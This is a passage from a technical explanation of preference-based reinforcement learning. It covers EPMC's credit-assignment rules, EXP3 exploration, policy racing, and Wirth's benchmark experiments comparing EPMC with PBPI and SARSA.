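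Giving every choice even prior odds is reasonable at the start, but the agent soon has better information. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that right is better than up at A1 and knows nothing about C2. The judge then prefers the detour, which went up at A1. An agent that used its existing knowledge as the prior would conclude that the detour probably won because of C2. Under the same d/K assumption, the probability that the detour's choice was the better one is 0.95 at C2 and 0.14 at A1. The rule gives 0.75 at both squares because it ignores what the agent already knows about A1.

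Its inventors kept the prior at 1/2 because using the observed probabilities took too much time and caused numerical instability. There is no short formula like (K + 1)/(2K) when the probabilities differ between states. Ignoring the observed probabilities matters most late in learning, when the agent is sure about most states and could use each preference to investigate the few that remain uncertain.

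The prior also doesn't allow for two actions being equally good. At B1, going right to C1 or up to B2 may lead to equally short walks. The agent will still credit one action over the other after each comparison, but the credits should roughly cancel out over many comparisons.

### Mistakes outside the overlap

The first assumption, that the agent acts optimally outside the overlap, fails on the grid. An agent at A2 could go right to B2 and reach E5 in seven moves, so moving up from A1 need not lose any points. The detour loses two points only because of a mistake at A2, where the policy steps back down. The direct walk never visits A2, and the only shared square where the two walks move differently is A1. When the direct walk beats the detour, the agent therefore assigns probability 1 to right being better than up at A1.

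This conclusion goes out of date once the agent learns to go right from A2. EPMC doesn't have the optimal policy, so outside the overlap it follows the best policy it has found so far. The assumption is therefore least accurate at the start of training.

Luck outside the overlap can also decide a comparison. In Wirth's 5 × 5 grid, a chosen move succeeds only half the time, so one walk may be preferred because it had better luck on squares the other never reached. The agent will then wrongly credit the overlapping choices. If luck favours neither action, these errors average out, but this takes more preferences.

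Another problem arises when the judge knows something the agent doesn't. Wirth et al. note that explicit credit assignment requires the judge's evaluation to have the Markov property, meaning that it depends only on the states and actions as the agent describes them. Suppose the agent sometimes carries a parcel that mustn't get wet, but its state includes only the square it stands on. The judge may object strongly to the puddle when the agent has the parcel and hardly at all when it doesn't. The agent will then store a single value for going up at C2 that averages the two situations.

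### The numeric rule

The probabilistic rule gives the same credit at every overlapping state, wherever that state falls in a trajectory. With the numeric rule, the agent uses each state's position to estimate how the remaining parts of the two trajectories compare.

Let R₁ be the return of the preferred trajectory and R₂ the return of the other, and write R₁ = x · R₂. For the detour and the puddle walk, x is −10/−12, or about 0.83. The rule requires all rewards to have the same sign, and someone has to tell the agent which sign it is. x is below 1 if the rewards are all negative, as on the grid, and above 1 if they are all positive.

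The agent wants to know the corresponding factor y for the part of each trajectory that follows a shared state. Since the preference covers only the whole trajectories, the rule estimates y by assuming that the rewards within a trajectory vary little, so that each step earns about the trajectory's average reward, r̄. The return of n steps is then a geometric series:

R ≈ r̄ · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) = r̄ · S(n), where S(n) = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

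Without discounting, S(n) is simply n. Suppose the trajectories have n₁ and n₂ steps in total, of which m₁ and m₂ come after the shared state. The full returns give r̄₁ · S(n₁) ≈ x · r̄₂ · S(n₂). The remaining returns are r̄₁ · S(m₁) and r̄₂ · S(m₂). Dividing one by the other and substituting for r̄₁/r̄₂ gives

y ≈ x · z, where z = [S(m₁) · S(n₂)] / [S(m₂) · S(n₁)].

The agent can calculate z by counting steps. Because x is unknown, the agent sets it to 1, a cautious guess that means "at least slightly better". It then records a relative Q-value of y − 1.

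At C2, both the detour and the puddle walk have five moves left. The detour has ten moves in total and the puddle walk eight, so

z = (5 · 8) / (5 · 10) = 0.8.

The detour was preferred although it was longer, so the agent infers that its moves had a smaller penalty on average. It concludes that the penalty for going right from C2 is at most about 0.8 times the penalty for going up. The true ratio is 5/9, or 0.56. Using the correct value of x would have given 0.67, which is still too high because the rule spreads the puddle's penalty evenly over all eight moves.

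At A1, where both walks begin, z is (10 · 8)/(8 · 10) = 1. The agent records a difference of zero and avoids the wrong conclusion it reached from the same preference under the probabilistic rule. But z is always 1 at a shared starting state, whatever the walks' lengths, so with x set to exactly 1, the agent learns nothing there from any of the four pairs. If x were slightly below 1, the agent would learn a little from each comparison, but the one the detour won would push it slightly in the wrong direction.

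The numeric rule also fails to use a preference at C2. When the direct walk beats the ten-move walk through the puddle, z is (5 · 10)/(5 · 8) = 1.25. This implies that going right from C2 was the worse choice, even though the walk that went right won. EPMC discards estimates that contradict the preference, on the grounds that they are probably errors. With the true x for this pair, 8/14, the estimate would have been 0.71, which correctly makes going right the better choice.

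Some discarded estimates are right about which choice was better, because the winner of a comparison can do worse than the loser after the state they share. Suppose every move costs one point and a walk of eight moves beats one of twelve. The walks share a square from which the winner took six more moves and the loser five, so the loser made the better choice there. The formula gives z = 1.8, and multiplying by the true x of 8/12 gives 1.2, which is exactly right. The agent discards the estimate because it cannot tell this case from the previous one.

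### Why EPMC averages two kinds of error

Setting x, the ratio of the two rollouts' total returns, to 1 biases every estimate towards no difference between the actions. Suppose a cart earns one point for each step that it keeps its pole upright. One rollout lasts 200 steps and another lasts 100, and after 50 steps both are in the same state, where they take different actions. Without discounting, the remaining returns are 150 and 50, so their true ratio, y, is 3. The ratio of the fractions of return remaining, z, is (150/200)/(50/100) = 1.5. With x set to 1, the agent estimates y as 1.5 and records a relative Q-value of 0.5 when it should be 2.

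For the losing action, the true relative value is 1/3 − 1, or −0.67, and the estimate is 1/1.5 − 1, or −0.33. This estimate is too high, whereas the one for the winning action was too low. EPMC stores the two directions separately, then averages its direct estimates with those it derived from the opposite direction.

The errors partly cancel if each action sometimes wins. For example, if an action wins one such comparison and loses another by the same margin, the two estimates are 0.5 and −0.33, which average 0.08. The true values are 2 and −0.67, which average 0.67. The error of 0.59 is smaller than the 1.5 from the win alone. If the action wins every time, its direct estimates are always too low and the derived estimates for its rival are always too high, so averaging cannot correct either. The agent still ranks the two actions correctly, but it underestimates the difference.

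Discounting weakens the estimates further. With γ = 0.98, the factor in the pole example falls from 1.5 to 1.32. S(n) can't exceed 50, however many steps there are, so lengths matter less in long trajectories. For two rollouts of 1,000 and 500 steps that share a state after 100 steps, the factor is 1.125 without discounting but practically 1 with it, so the agent can learn almost nothing from where the shared state occurred.

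### Which tasks have nearly uniform rewards?

The assumption fits tasks in which every step carries the same penalty or reward, such as finding the shortest path or keeping a pole upright for as long as possible. Planning and navigation also fit if each step takes the same time or carries the same penalty. All three benchmark tasks used for *EPMC* are of this kind. The agent loses a point per step in the mountain car task and in acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), and earns one per step in the inverted pendulum task.

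If the rewards are exactly uniform, though, the agent hardly needs a judge. It is already given the sign of the rewards, so it can rank trajectories by counting their steps. In the mountain car task, for example, it could work out that the shorter trajectory is better. Preferences add information only when the average reward differs between trajectories, as it does on the grid because of the puddle. The rule is therefore most useful for tasks that only approximately satisfy the assumption.

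It is much less suitable when a few steps account for most of the return. In Zhao's scoring of the chemotherapy task, a death subtracts 60 points in a single month. In Wirth's 5 × 5 grid, the best square gives 256 times the reward of the worst. The formula for z depends only on the lengths. If the puddle walk had lost its four extra points before reaching C2, the two moves there would have been equally good, but the formula would still give 0.8.

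The rule's inventors also include games in which every move earns zero until the final result. Most rewards in such a game are identical, but the entire result comes after any position that two games share, so without discounting y should equal x regardless of length. Suppose a player gets a good result after 40 moves and a worse one after 60, both positive, from games that share a position after ten moves. The formula gives z = (30/40)/(50/60) = 0.9, which is below 1, so EPMC discards the estimate even though the move at that position may have won the better game.

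Wirth et al. later judged the numeric rule more reliable than the probabilistic one and said it needs fewer preferences, but they added that many domains do not have uniform rewards.

### From pairs to a choice of action

Both rules compare actions two at a time. To act, the agent has to combine these comparisons into one value for each action.

For the probabilistic rule, EPMC uses pairwise coupling, a method that turns comparisons between pairs into a probability for each option. Let pᵢ be the probability that action i is the best of k actions, and let rᵢⱼ be the probability that i is better than j. The method treats rᵢⱼ as i's share of the probability that the two actions have between them:

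rᵢⱼ = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so pᵢ + pⱼ = pᵢ / rᵢⱼ.

Adding up pᵢ + pⱼ over the k − 1 other actions counts pᵢ a total of k − 1 times and every other probability once. Since all the probabilities sum to 1, the total is 1 + (k − 2)pᵢ. Solving for pᵢ gives a formula that Price and colleagues published in 1995:

pᵢ = 1 / (Σ 1/rᵢⱼ − (k − 2)).

The cart example in the description of PBPI's label ranker has 0.9 for right against left, 0.6 for right against idle and 0.7 for idle against left. For right, the formula gives 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.6 − 1) = 0.563. Idle gets 0.341 and left 0.081. These add up to 0.985 rather than 1 because the three comparisons aren't perfectly consistent. In *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, Wu, Lin and Weng therefore divide each number by the total, which gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

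PBPI would add up the vote shares instead. Both methods choose the right option in this example, but they can disagree when there are many options. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues gave the best class a probability of 71 per cent, the second 24 per cent, and the others 5 per cent between them. They added random errors to the pairwise probabilities and repeated the test 1,000 times for between 4 and 128 classes. As the number of classes grew, the method that added up the shares came close to choosing between the top two at random. The formula from Price and colleagues also lost accuracy, but not as much.

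On real classification data with few classes, the methods made similar numbers of errors, so the choice between them probably matters little in EPMC's benchmark tasks, which have three actions each. But coupling also gives the poorer actions a probability, which helps the agent decide how often to try them again.

The numeric rule produces relative differences instead of probabilities, so coupling doesn't apply. EPMC averages each action's differences from all the others. Suppose three actions have expected costs of 5, 9 and 10. The first costs 44 per cent less than the second and 50 per cent less than the third, an average of 47 per cent less. The second averages 35 per cent more than the others, and the third 56 per cent more. With exact ratios, these averages always put the actions in the right order. With EPMC's cautious estimates they may not, because an action whose comparisons happened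 to come at a shared starting state will look no better than the others.

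## How can bandit exploration be combined with preference updates?

EPMC turns its comparisons into a value for each action, but it must still decide which actions to try next. If it always took the action with the highest value, one misleading early comparison could stop it from ever trying a good action again. PBPI's equal sampling avoids this but uses many comparisons on actions that keep losing. Wirth and Fürnkranz chose a bandit rule instead, so that EPMC tries promising actions more often without ever ruling out the others.

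### One bandit for each state

*Relax but stay in control* (2013) describes using a separate bandit in each state, with the actions available there as its arms. The grid then needs only 25 bandits with at most four arms each. The paper points out that using a single bandit with one arm for every policy is computationally infeasible. On the grid, that bandit would need up to 4²⁵ arms, or about 10¹⁵, because a policy assigns one of four moves to each of the 25 squares.

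These bandits depend on one another because an action's value changes with what the agent does later. There is also no reward for each state, because the judge gives a single preference between two whole trajectories. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* avoids this second problem because its setting provides a preference in every state, as when a user picks one of two items on a recommendation page. EPMC has to construct a reward for each state using one of its two credit rules.

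### Exploring the environment and the judge's taste

An agent can be uncertain about its environment or about the judge's preferences. It may know where every move on the grid leads but not whether the judge minds puddles, or it may know that the judge hates puddles but not which squares are wet. It can find the wet squares by walking around, even if nobody judges the walks, but it can learn the judge's preferences only from verdicts.

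EPMC uses the same random choices to learn what different moves lead to and to show the judge different kinds of behaviour. Other algorithms separate these two kinds of exploration. Akrour and colleagues, for example, gave a bonus to policies that visited different states from earlier ones, so that the judge would see something new. Their agent needed many more trajectories between questions because it had to search for a good policy before each one. Wirth left open whether it is better to combine the two kinds of exploration or separate them.

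*UBP2* (2026) plans where to explore, whereas EPMC, which has no model of the environment, has to rely on chance. The UBP2 agent learns models of the reward, the environment and the long-term value, and uses them to plan trajectories. It scores each candidate trajectory by its predicted return plus the uncertainty of all three models. A trajectory with a lower predicted return can therefore still score well if its outcome or the judge's preference is hard to predict. In most tasks, this method succeeded earlier than both planning without the uncertainty bonus and methods without a model of the environment.

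### How EXP3 chooses

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) designed EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") for a gambler who cannot assume that each machine's payouts follow a fixed probability distribution. One of their examples is choosing a route for data through a network when the cost of each route varies in ways that are hard to model.

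Each of the K actions starts with a weight of 1. An exploration rate η, between 0 and 1, stays fixed throughout. In every round, the agent takes these steps:

1. Choose an action at random, giving action i the probability pᵢ = (1 − η) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + η/K, where wᵢ is its weight.
2. Observe the gain x of the chosen action, which must lie between 0 and 1.
3. Set the estimated gain to x/pᵢ for the chosen action and to 0 for all the others.
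4. Multiply each action's weight by exp(η · estimated gain / K).

The term η/K sets a minimum probability for every action. Without it, an action with low gains at first might never be tried again, and the agent would not notice if its gains became high.

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which the agent did not choose the action. If the agent chooses an action with a probability of one in ten, the estimate for that round is ten times the action's gain. For an action with probability p and gain x, the average estimate is p · (x/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = x. The estimate is therefore correct on average for every action, even though the agent sees only one gain per round.

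Auer and colleagues measured regret against the best single action, meaning the one that would have earned the most if the agent had chosen it in every round. If G is that action's total gain, EXP3's expected regret is at most

(e − 1) · η · G + K · ln K / η.

The first term grows with η and the second shrinks, so an intermediate η gives the lowest bound on regret. If the agent knows a value g that G cannot exceed, such as the number of rounds, it can choose η to keep the regret below 2.63 · √(g · K · ln K). With three actions and 1,000 rounds, η should be about 0.044 and the regret is at most 151 points. Over 100,000 rounds the bound is about 1,510 points, so the bound per round falls from 0.15 to 0.015. These bounds hold for any sequence of gains. Auer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(K · T) over T rounds.

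### Replacing the payout with an estimate

EPMC uses the same formula in every state, but replaces the observed gain with Q̃(s, a), the value of action a in state s that it has estimated from preferences. With |A| actions, the probability of choosing a is

π(a | s) = (1 − η) · exp(η · G(s, a)/|A|) / Σ_b exp(η · G(s, b)/|A|) + η/|A|,

where G(s, a) is the sum of Q̃(s, a)/π(a | s) over all rounds so far. Wirth and Fürnkranz chose EXP3 because it needs few assumptions about the payouts and never stops exploring. An agent that settled on a policy too early might not have learned enough about the judge's taste.

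Take the cart that can push right, stay idle or push left, for which pairwise coupling gave values of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With η = 0.3, the floor is 0.1 and each sum is multiplied by 0.1 before the exponential. The first update is:

| Action | Estimated value | Old probability | Value divided by probability | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.57 | 0.333 | 1.71 | 1.186 | 0.350 |
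| Idle | 0.35 | 0.333 | 1.05 | 1.111 | 0.334 |
| Left | 0.08 | 0.333 | 0.24 | 1.024 | 0.316 |

The probabilities hardly move, so a single misleading verdict does little harm. The value of η determines both how quickly they move and how far they can go. With three actions:

| η | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Ratio of weights if one action's sum leads by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
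| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 20 |

With a small η the agent can end up choosing one action almost all the time, but it takes a long time to get there. With a large η it reacts quickly but continues to choose almost at random. (In Wirth's experiments, extreme values of η usually did worse than moderate ones.)

The update in the first table raised the weights of all three actions because EPMC's published formula does not set the update to zero for actions the agent did not try. In standard EXP3, if the values stayed the same, the sum for pushing right would gain an average of 0.22 per round on the sum for staying idle, and the probability of pushing right would approach 0.8. If every action gets an update in every round, dividing by the probability means that an action gains less the more often the agent chooses it, so the probabilities settle at about 0.56 for right, 0.34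 for idle and 0.10 for left. Taken literally, the formula therefore makes the agent explore much more than the floor alone would require.

### When to explore during a rollout

In each round, EPMC draws one starting state, generates several rollouts from it and asks the judge to compare every pair. The agent chooses its actions as follows:

- In the first rollout, it uses EXP3 at every step.
- In later rollouts, it follows its current best policy until it reaches a state that an earlier rollout in the same round visited. There it uses EXP3, and it goes back to the current policy in the next unvisited state.

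Suppose the first rollout on the grid is the puddle walk. The second starts in A1, which the first has visited, so the agent uses EXP3 and happens to go right again. It also repeats the first rollout's moves at B1 and C1. At C2, EXP3 selects right instead of up, and the agent enters D2. The first rollout never visited D2 or D3, so the agent follows its current policy there. At D4 and E4 it uses EXP3 again and reaches E5, completing the direct walk. C2 is the only shared square where the two rollouts made different moves. If the judge prefers the direct walk, all the credit goes to moving right at C2.

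The rule creates different choices in shared states and, to suit the probabilistic credit rule, keeps the agent on its best known path elsewhere.

EXP3 is an imperfect fit because it can choose the same action for both rollouts, which teaches the agent nothing about that state. In an ordinary bandit problem, repeating an arm still provides information about it. If the probabilities of three actions have reached 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two independent choices are the same 66 per cent of the time. When they differ, the comparison includes the most probable action 94 per cent of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time under PBPI's equal sampling. EXP3 therefore makes useful comparisons less frequent but focuses them more on the most probable action. Wirth describes the agent as choosing an action that differs from the earlier one, which would solve this problem, but the published pseudocode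 draws from EXP3 and allows repeats.

Forcing a different action would make the favourite lose more often than it should, though. The first rollout explores at every step, so with η = 0.3 and three actions it departs from the favourite at least one time in five, or about 40 times in 200 steps. Later rollouts explore only in shared states, so they are likely to do better. If all the rollouts draw from the same probabilities, the first rollout's disadvantage affects every action equally on average and only adds noise. But if later rollouts have to avoid the first one's choice, the favourite will appear mostly in the first rollout, which is more likely to lose.

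### Letting old comparisons fade

EPMC can work with one starting state per round because it updates its table gradually, at the learning rate α, rather than starting afresh as PBPI does.

With α = 0.1, a new estimate has a weight of 10 per cent, which falls to about 3.5 per cent after ten more updates to the same entry. Setting α to 1 would overwrite the entry with each update. An estimate loses weight only when a new one arrives for the same state and pair of actions, so the table keeps what the agent has learned about a rarely visited square.

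The fading helps with comparisons that go out of date, such as the one at C1, which favoured right over up before the policy learned to avoid the puddle. Suppose the table gives right a value of 0.9 over up when the policy changes. If up then wins every comparison and C1 is the only shared square where the walks differ, each new estimate is 0. With α = 0.1, the stored value drops below 0.5 after six updates. With α = 0.5, one update is enough, but a single misleading verdict could also reverse a correct entry.

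EXP3, however, does not discount old updates in its sums. In the standard version, an action that has led by an average of 0.4 over 100 updates has a lead of 40. If the values then reverse, removing that lead takes about another 100 updates, during which the agent explores using outdated information. The literal version of EPMC's formula recovers sooner because its brake keeps the leads small. Outdated sums do not directly affect the final policy, which ignores them and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

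### Why EXP3's guarantee no longer applies

Auer and colleagues assume that the agent observes the gain of the action it chose, whereas EPMC only has an estimate from a credit rule. Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the agent tries an action, but not for errors in the estimate. On the grid, for example, every walk starts at A1, where the numeric rule records a difference of zero whichever walk wins. Unless some walks return to A1 later, all actions there have equal sums, and the agent will choose among them at random however long it trains.

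The numeric rule's estimates also have no fixed upper limit. The proof of EXP3's guarantee relies on gains between 0 and 1, which keep the exponent in the weight update from exceeding 1. Auer and colleagues allow other ranges, but the agent has to know the range beforehand to rescale the gains.

A more serious problem is that the gains depend on the agent's policy. EXP3 can handle gains that change over time, but its guarantee assumes the whole sequence was fixed in advance. At C1, moving up returns −10 while the policy still walks into the puddle and −6 once the policy avoids it. Moving right always returns −8. Suppose the agent visits C1 seventy times before the policy improves and thirty times afterwards. Moving up would have returned −880 in total and moving right −800, so moving right is the best single action in hindsight. An agent could have no regret relative to that action and still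 not have learned to move up.

Auer and colleagues also have a version that competes with a changing sequence of actions, and its regret bound grows with the number of changes. This would allow for the switch from right to up at C1, but it too assumes that the gains do not depend on what the agent does.

*Relax but stay in control* describes a scheme with a separate learner in each state, where the feedback to each learner depends on the policy that all the learners form together. The scheme guarantees that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. However, the feedback comes from numerical costs, which a preference-based agent never receives.

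The algorithm in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) keeps the gains from shifting by working backwards from the last stage, as the 2020 preference algorithm with finite-time guarantees does. EPMC gives up this stability to learn about early and late choices from the same rollouts.

### Choosing states instead of actions

A bandit rule can also choose which states to start rollouts from. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout sampling approximate policy iteration*, improved the reward-based classifier method that PBPI builds on. They found that the method wasted most of its rollouts in states where the actions were almost equally good. It also wasted rollouts in states where the best action was obvious early, because it always used its full allowance.

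They therefore treated each state as an arm. To pull it, the agent runs one rollout for every action in that state. In the most successful version, the agent always samples the state with the highest value of

D + √(1/(1 + c)),

where D is the estimated gap between the best action and the second best, and c is the number of times it has sampled the state. The agent thus favours states with a clear winner and states it knows little about. It stops sampling a state and adds it to the training data when

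D ≥ √(w² · ln((|A| − 1)/δ) / (2c)),

where w is the range of possible differences and δ is the accepted probability of choosing the wrong action. With three actions, w = 1 and δ = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 is enough after six samples, while a gap of 0.1 takes 150. Giving every state 150 samples would waste 144 on the first one.

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis tested this on the pendulum and mountain car tasks, with 375 runs per method. On the pendulum, their best version had found 180 successful policies by 4,000 samples per run, making success about six times as likely as with the original method. The original had no successes below 2,000 samples. The differences were smaller on the mountain car. Overall, they report using up to an order of magnitude fewer rollouts.

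In preliminary experiments they also tried to save rollouts by choosing among the actions within a state, as EPMC does, but this alone saved little compared with choosing among states. The result may not hold for preferences, because their method counted rollouts rather than comparisons, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of actions. Still, it suggests that EPMC might save many rollouts if it chose starting states where it still has something to learn. The same stopping rule could work with the share of comparisons that an action wins, because it only requires numbers within a known range. The agent would still need a simulator that can start in any state.

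### Racing whole policies

If the options are complete policies, the agent doesn't have to assign credit, because a preference between two trajectories is direct evidence about the policies that produced them. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) take this approach in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm*. They describe each policy with a few parameters, which avoids the problem of having 10¹⁵ policies. In their version of the chemotherapy task, two parameters determine how the dose depends on tumour size and toxicity.

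An evolutionary search generates seven candidate policies, keeps the best three and uses them to generate the next seven. To find the best three, the algorithm runs a race. It produces rollouts from each policy and compares every rollout of one policy with every rollout of another. One policy beats another if its rollouts win more than half of these comparisons. After n rollouts from each, the algorithm puts a margin of error around the observed share of wins:

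√(ln(2K²N/δ) / (2n)),

where K is the number of candidates, N the maximum number of rollouts for each and δ the accepted probability of a mistake. Once the range no longer includes one half, the algorithm has decided that pair. It also stops comparing two policies when it has already selected or rejected both.

Such comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose policy A returns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B returns 1, 6 or 8, and C returns 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine possible comparisons. The algorithm therefore ranks each policy by how many others it beats, so these three tie. With enough rollouts, it selects the top policies by this measure with probability at least 1 − δ in a single race, but this guarantee does not cover the whole evolutionary search.

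Racing reduces the number of rollouts, but it can require an enormous number of preferences. With seven candidates, a limit of 100 rollouts each and δ = 0.2, the margin after 100 rollouts is 0.23, so a policy must win about 73 per cent of its comparisons with another before the algorithm can conclude that it is better. (Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduce the margin somewhat by adjusting it during the race.) By then the algorithm has made 10,000 comparisons for that pair, and there are 21 pairs, so a program has to make the comparisons instead of a person.

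The guarantee does not require most of these comparisons. The margin depends on the number of rollouts, because all 10,000 comparisons reuse the same 200 trajectories. If the judge compared the first rollout of one policy with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, 100 comparisons per pair of policies would satisfy the same bound. A single generation could still require up to 2,100 preferences. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to answer some of the comparisons in the judge's place.

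They tested their method on simulated patients against PBPI, SARSA (a standard reward-based algorithm), and a reward-based version of their own evolutionary search. Each method could use up to 10,000 simulated treatments. No other method did better than preference-based racing on both toxicity and tumour size. SARSA increased its total reward fastest, and PBPI ended with a lower total reward than the other learning methods. But with fewer than 4,000 treatments, more patients survived under racing and PBPI than under the two reward-based methods. The experiment measured learning speed in simulated treatments, so it does not show whether racing would take less of a judge's time than PBPI.

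Racing also requires someone to choose a suitable formula for the policy, which *EPMC* describes as an obstacle for non-expert users. For example, if the formula bases each move on a simple weighted sum of the grid coordinates, no policy can go up at B2 and D2 but right at C2, so racing cannot find one that does. EPMC's table can store a different move for every square.

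## How many preferences did attribution and exploration save?

In Wirth's experiments, EPMC learned two of three control tasks with about as many preferences as PBPI uses in a single round. The size of the saving depends on how many rounds PBPI would have needed, but Wirth did not run PBPI to find out. The experiments provide stronger evidence about which credit rule works better and how often the agent should update its policy.

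### Three tasks with a program as the judge

Wirth used the inverted pendulum task (also called cart pole), mountain car and acrobot. In acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a two-part pendulum above a line by applying force at the middle joint. Each task had three actions. To fit the states into a table, Wirth divided every measurement, such as an angle or a speed, into ten ranges. Cart pole and mountain car have two measurements each, which makes 100 states, while acrobot has four, which makes 10,000.

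A program supplied the preferences without error, always choosing the trajectory with the higher discounted return (γ = 0.98). This favored longer trajectories in cart pole and shorter ones in the other two tasks. In each round, the agent produced between two and ten trajectories and the program compared every pair. Wirth tried 1,000 combinations of settings for EPMC and reported the median and quartiles of 100 runs. The scores are for the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so they exclude any loss in performance from exploring.

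These are the smallest numbers of preferences per round with which each credit rule converged reliably:

| Task | States | Numeric rule | Probabilistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 100 | 1 | 15 |
| Mountain car | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Acrobot | 10,000 | 1 | 45 |

With the same total number of preferences, the numeric rule was also clearly better in cart pole and acrobot. In mountain car, the probabilistic rule was slightly faster, but the numeric rule produced a slightly better policy.

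Wirth attributes the numeric rule's success to its assumption of nearly uniform rewards, which these tasks satisfy exactly. The probabilistic rule lacks this assumption, and with ten overlapping states it has only a 55 per cent chance of being right about each one, so an agent that changes its policy after a single preference will often make it worse. Pooling 15 or 45 preferences probably helped because some of these errors cancelled out.

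### Why early updates helped

Once a rule had enough preferences per round to converge, adding more usually did not help. With the numeric rule and the same total number of preferences, an agent that updated its policy after every preference did better than one that collected 45 before updating. Wirth concludes that comparing trajectories from an improved policy is more useful than comparing more trajectories from the old one. On the grid, an agent that has learned to avoid the puddle can compare the direct walk with the detour. Without the update, it would keep walking through the puddle and relearning that this is bad.

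Many of the 45 preferences are also redundant. If a judge who never errs prefers A to B and B to C, the judge must also prefer A to C. A good sorting method can rank ten trajectories with at most 22 comparisons, so the other 23 preferences add nothing to the ranking. When the agent produces only two trajectories per round, no preference can be inferred from the others this way.

EPMC's update rule also favours short rounds. It combines all the estimates from a round and then moves each table entry once. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry moves 10 per cent of the way towards the new estimate, whether the round contained one preference or 45. If 45 separate rounds all gave the same estimate, they would move the entry 99 per cent of the way. A higher learning rate can make up for some of this, and Wirth tuned it.

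Short rounds need more trajectories, however:

| Preferences per round | Rounds needed for 900 preferences | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 15 | 60 | 360 |
| 45 | 20 | 200 |

EPMC updates its policy in a fraction of a second, so computation is not an obstacle. But a person would have to wait for two new trajectories before each of 900 judgements, which may be impractical if a robot has to produce them.

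### The count against PBPI

PBPI used 300 or more preferences per round. In cart pole and mountain car, EPMC converged before PBPI could have completed a second round, so Wirth left PBPI out of the graphs.

This calculation doesn't settle how many preferences EPMC saved. Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed PBPI up to ten rounds. If it needed all ten, or 3,000 preferences, and EPMC needed about 300, then EPMC saved nine-tenths of the preferences. If PBPI's first round already produced a good policy, EPMC saved almost nothing. The comparison may also be unfair to PBPI, because its settings came from experiments in which a program compared returns with hardly any effort. Nobody had tried to minimize the number of comparisons PBPI needed, whereas Wirth tuned EPMC extensively.

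Even a direct comparison would not show which change saved preferences. EPMC differs from PBPI in its credit assignment, exploration, reuse of old data, frequency of updates and use of a table, and Wirth did not test these changes one at a time. One could isolate the effect of credit assignment by changing EPMC only so that each preference updates just the first actions of the two rollouts. Replacing EXP3 with a uniformly random choice would isolate the effect of exploration, and setting the learning rate to 1 would show how much the old data contributes.

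Wirth nevertheless concludes that explicit credit assignment substantially reduces the number of preferences needed. The best evidence is Wirth's comparison of the two credit rules within the same algorithm. In acrobot, changing the rule reduced the preferences needed per round from 45 to one. This shows that a better way of spreading credit helps a great deal, but not how either rule compares with giving all the credit to the first action.

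### How much exploration was best?

Wirth also varied EXP3's exploration rate, η, with one preference per round. The numeric rule did best with η near 0.35 in cart pole and mountain car and near 0.6 in acrobot. With three actions, a rate of 0.35 means that the agent chooses each action between 12 and 77 per cent of the time. At 0.6, the range is 20 to 60 per cent.

How much η mattered depended on the task and the rule. In cart pole, the numeric rule converged with almost any value, but extreme values made the worst quarter of runs much worse. In mountain car, the numeric rule depended heavily on η, while the probabilistic rule gave nearly the same results at every value. The probabilistic rule performed poorly in the other two tasks. Its best cart pole runs converged with η around 0.7, but the median run had not converged after 600 preferences.

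These results come closest to testing whether EXP3 is useful at all. When η is near 1, EXP3 chooses almost uniformly at random, so the drop in performance at high η suggests that favouring promising actions helped the numeric rule. Doing so apparently made no difference to the probabilistic rule in mountain car. Wirth accepts that this version of EXP3 is probably unsuitable for some tasks and algorithms.

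### What the agent loses without rewards

Wirth compared EPMC with SARSA to measure what an agent loses by learning from preferences instead of rewards. After each step, SARSA adjusts the value of the action just taken, using the reward and the estimated value of the next action. A trajectory of 500 steps therefore allows about 500 adjustments. Both algorithms received the same number of trajectories, and EPMC compared them in groups of ten to get as many preferences as possible.

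SARSA learned much faster in cart pole and somewhat faster in acrobot. In mountain car it was only slightly ahead, and Wirth had to double the number of settings tried, from 625 to 1,250, to find one that beat EPMC. *EPMC* had earlier compared its method with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also passes each reward back to earlier actions. EPMC converged somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ) but found policies that were almost as good or better.

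Wirth then gave EPMC graded preferences, which included the exact ratio between the two returns. With uniform rewards, this removes the error that comes from setting x to 1 in the numeric rule. If the trajectories have n₁ and n₂ steps, of which m₁ and m₂ come after the shared state, then

y = x · z = [S(n₁)/S(n₂)] · [S(m₁) · S(n₂)] / [S(m₂) · S(n₁)] = S(m₁)/S(m₂),

which is the true ratio of the remaining returns. Yet graded preferences improved the results only slightly in all three tasks.

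The size of each preference therefore can't account for much of SARSA's lead. Wirth suggests that the main reason is probably aggregation: SARSA gets feedback on every state-action pair, while EPMC learns only about states that two trajectories share. But SARSA also has the advantage of passing values from one state to the next. A fairer test of aggregation would use the same rewards with an ordinary every-visit Monte Carlo method, which does not pass values between states.

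### When rewards are uneven

Wirth also tested the numeric rule on a 5 × 5 grid with uneven penalties. The agent had to cross from the upper left corner to the lower right. Wirth drew the step penalties from a normal distribution and measured how far EPMC's policy fell short of the best one found by SARSA:

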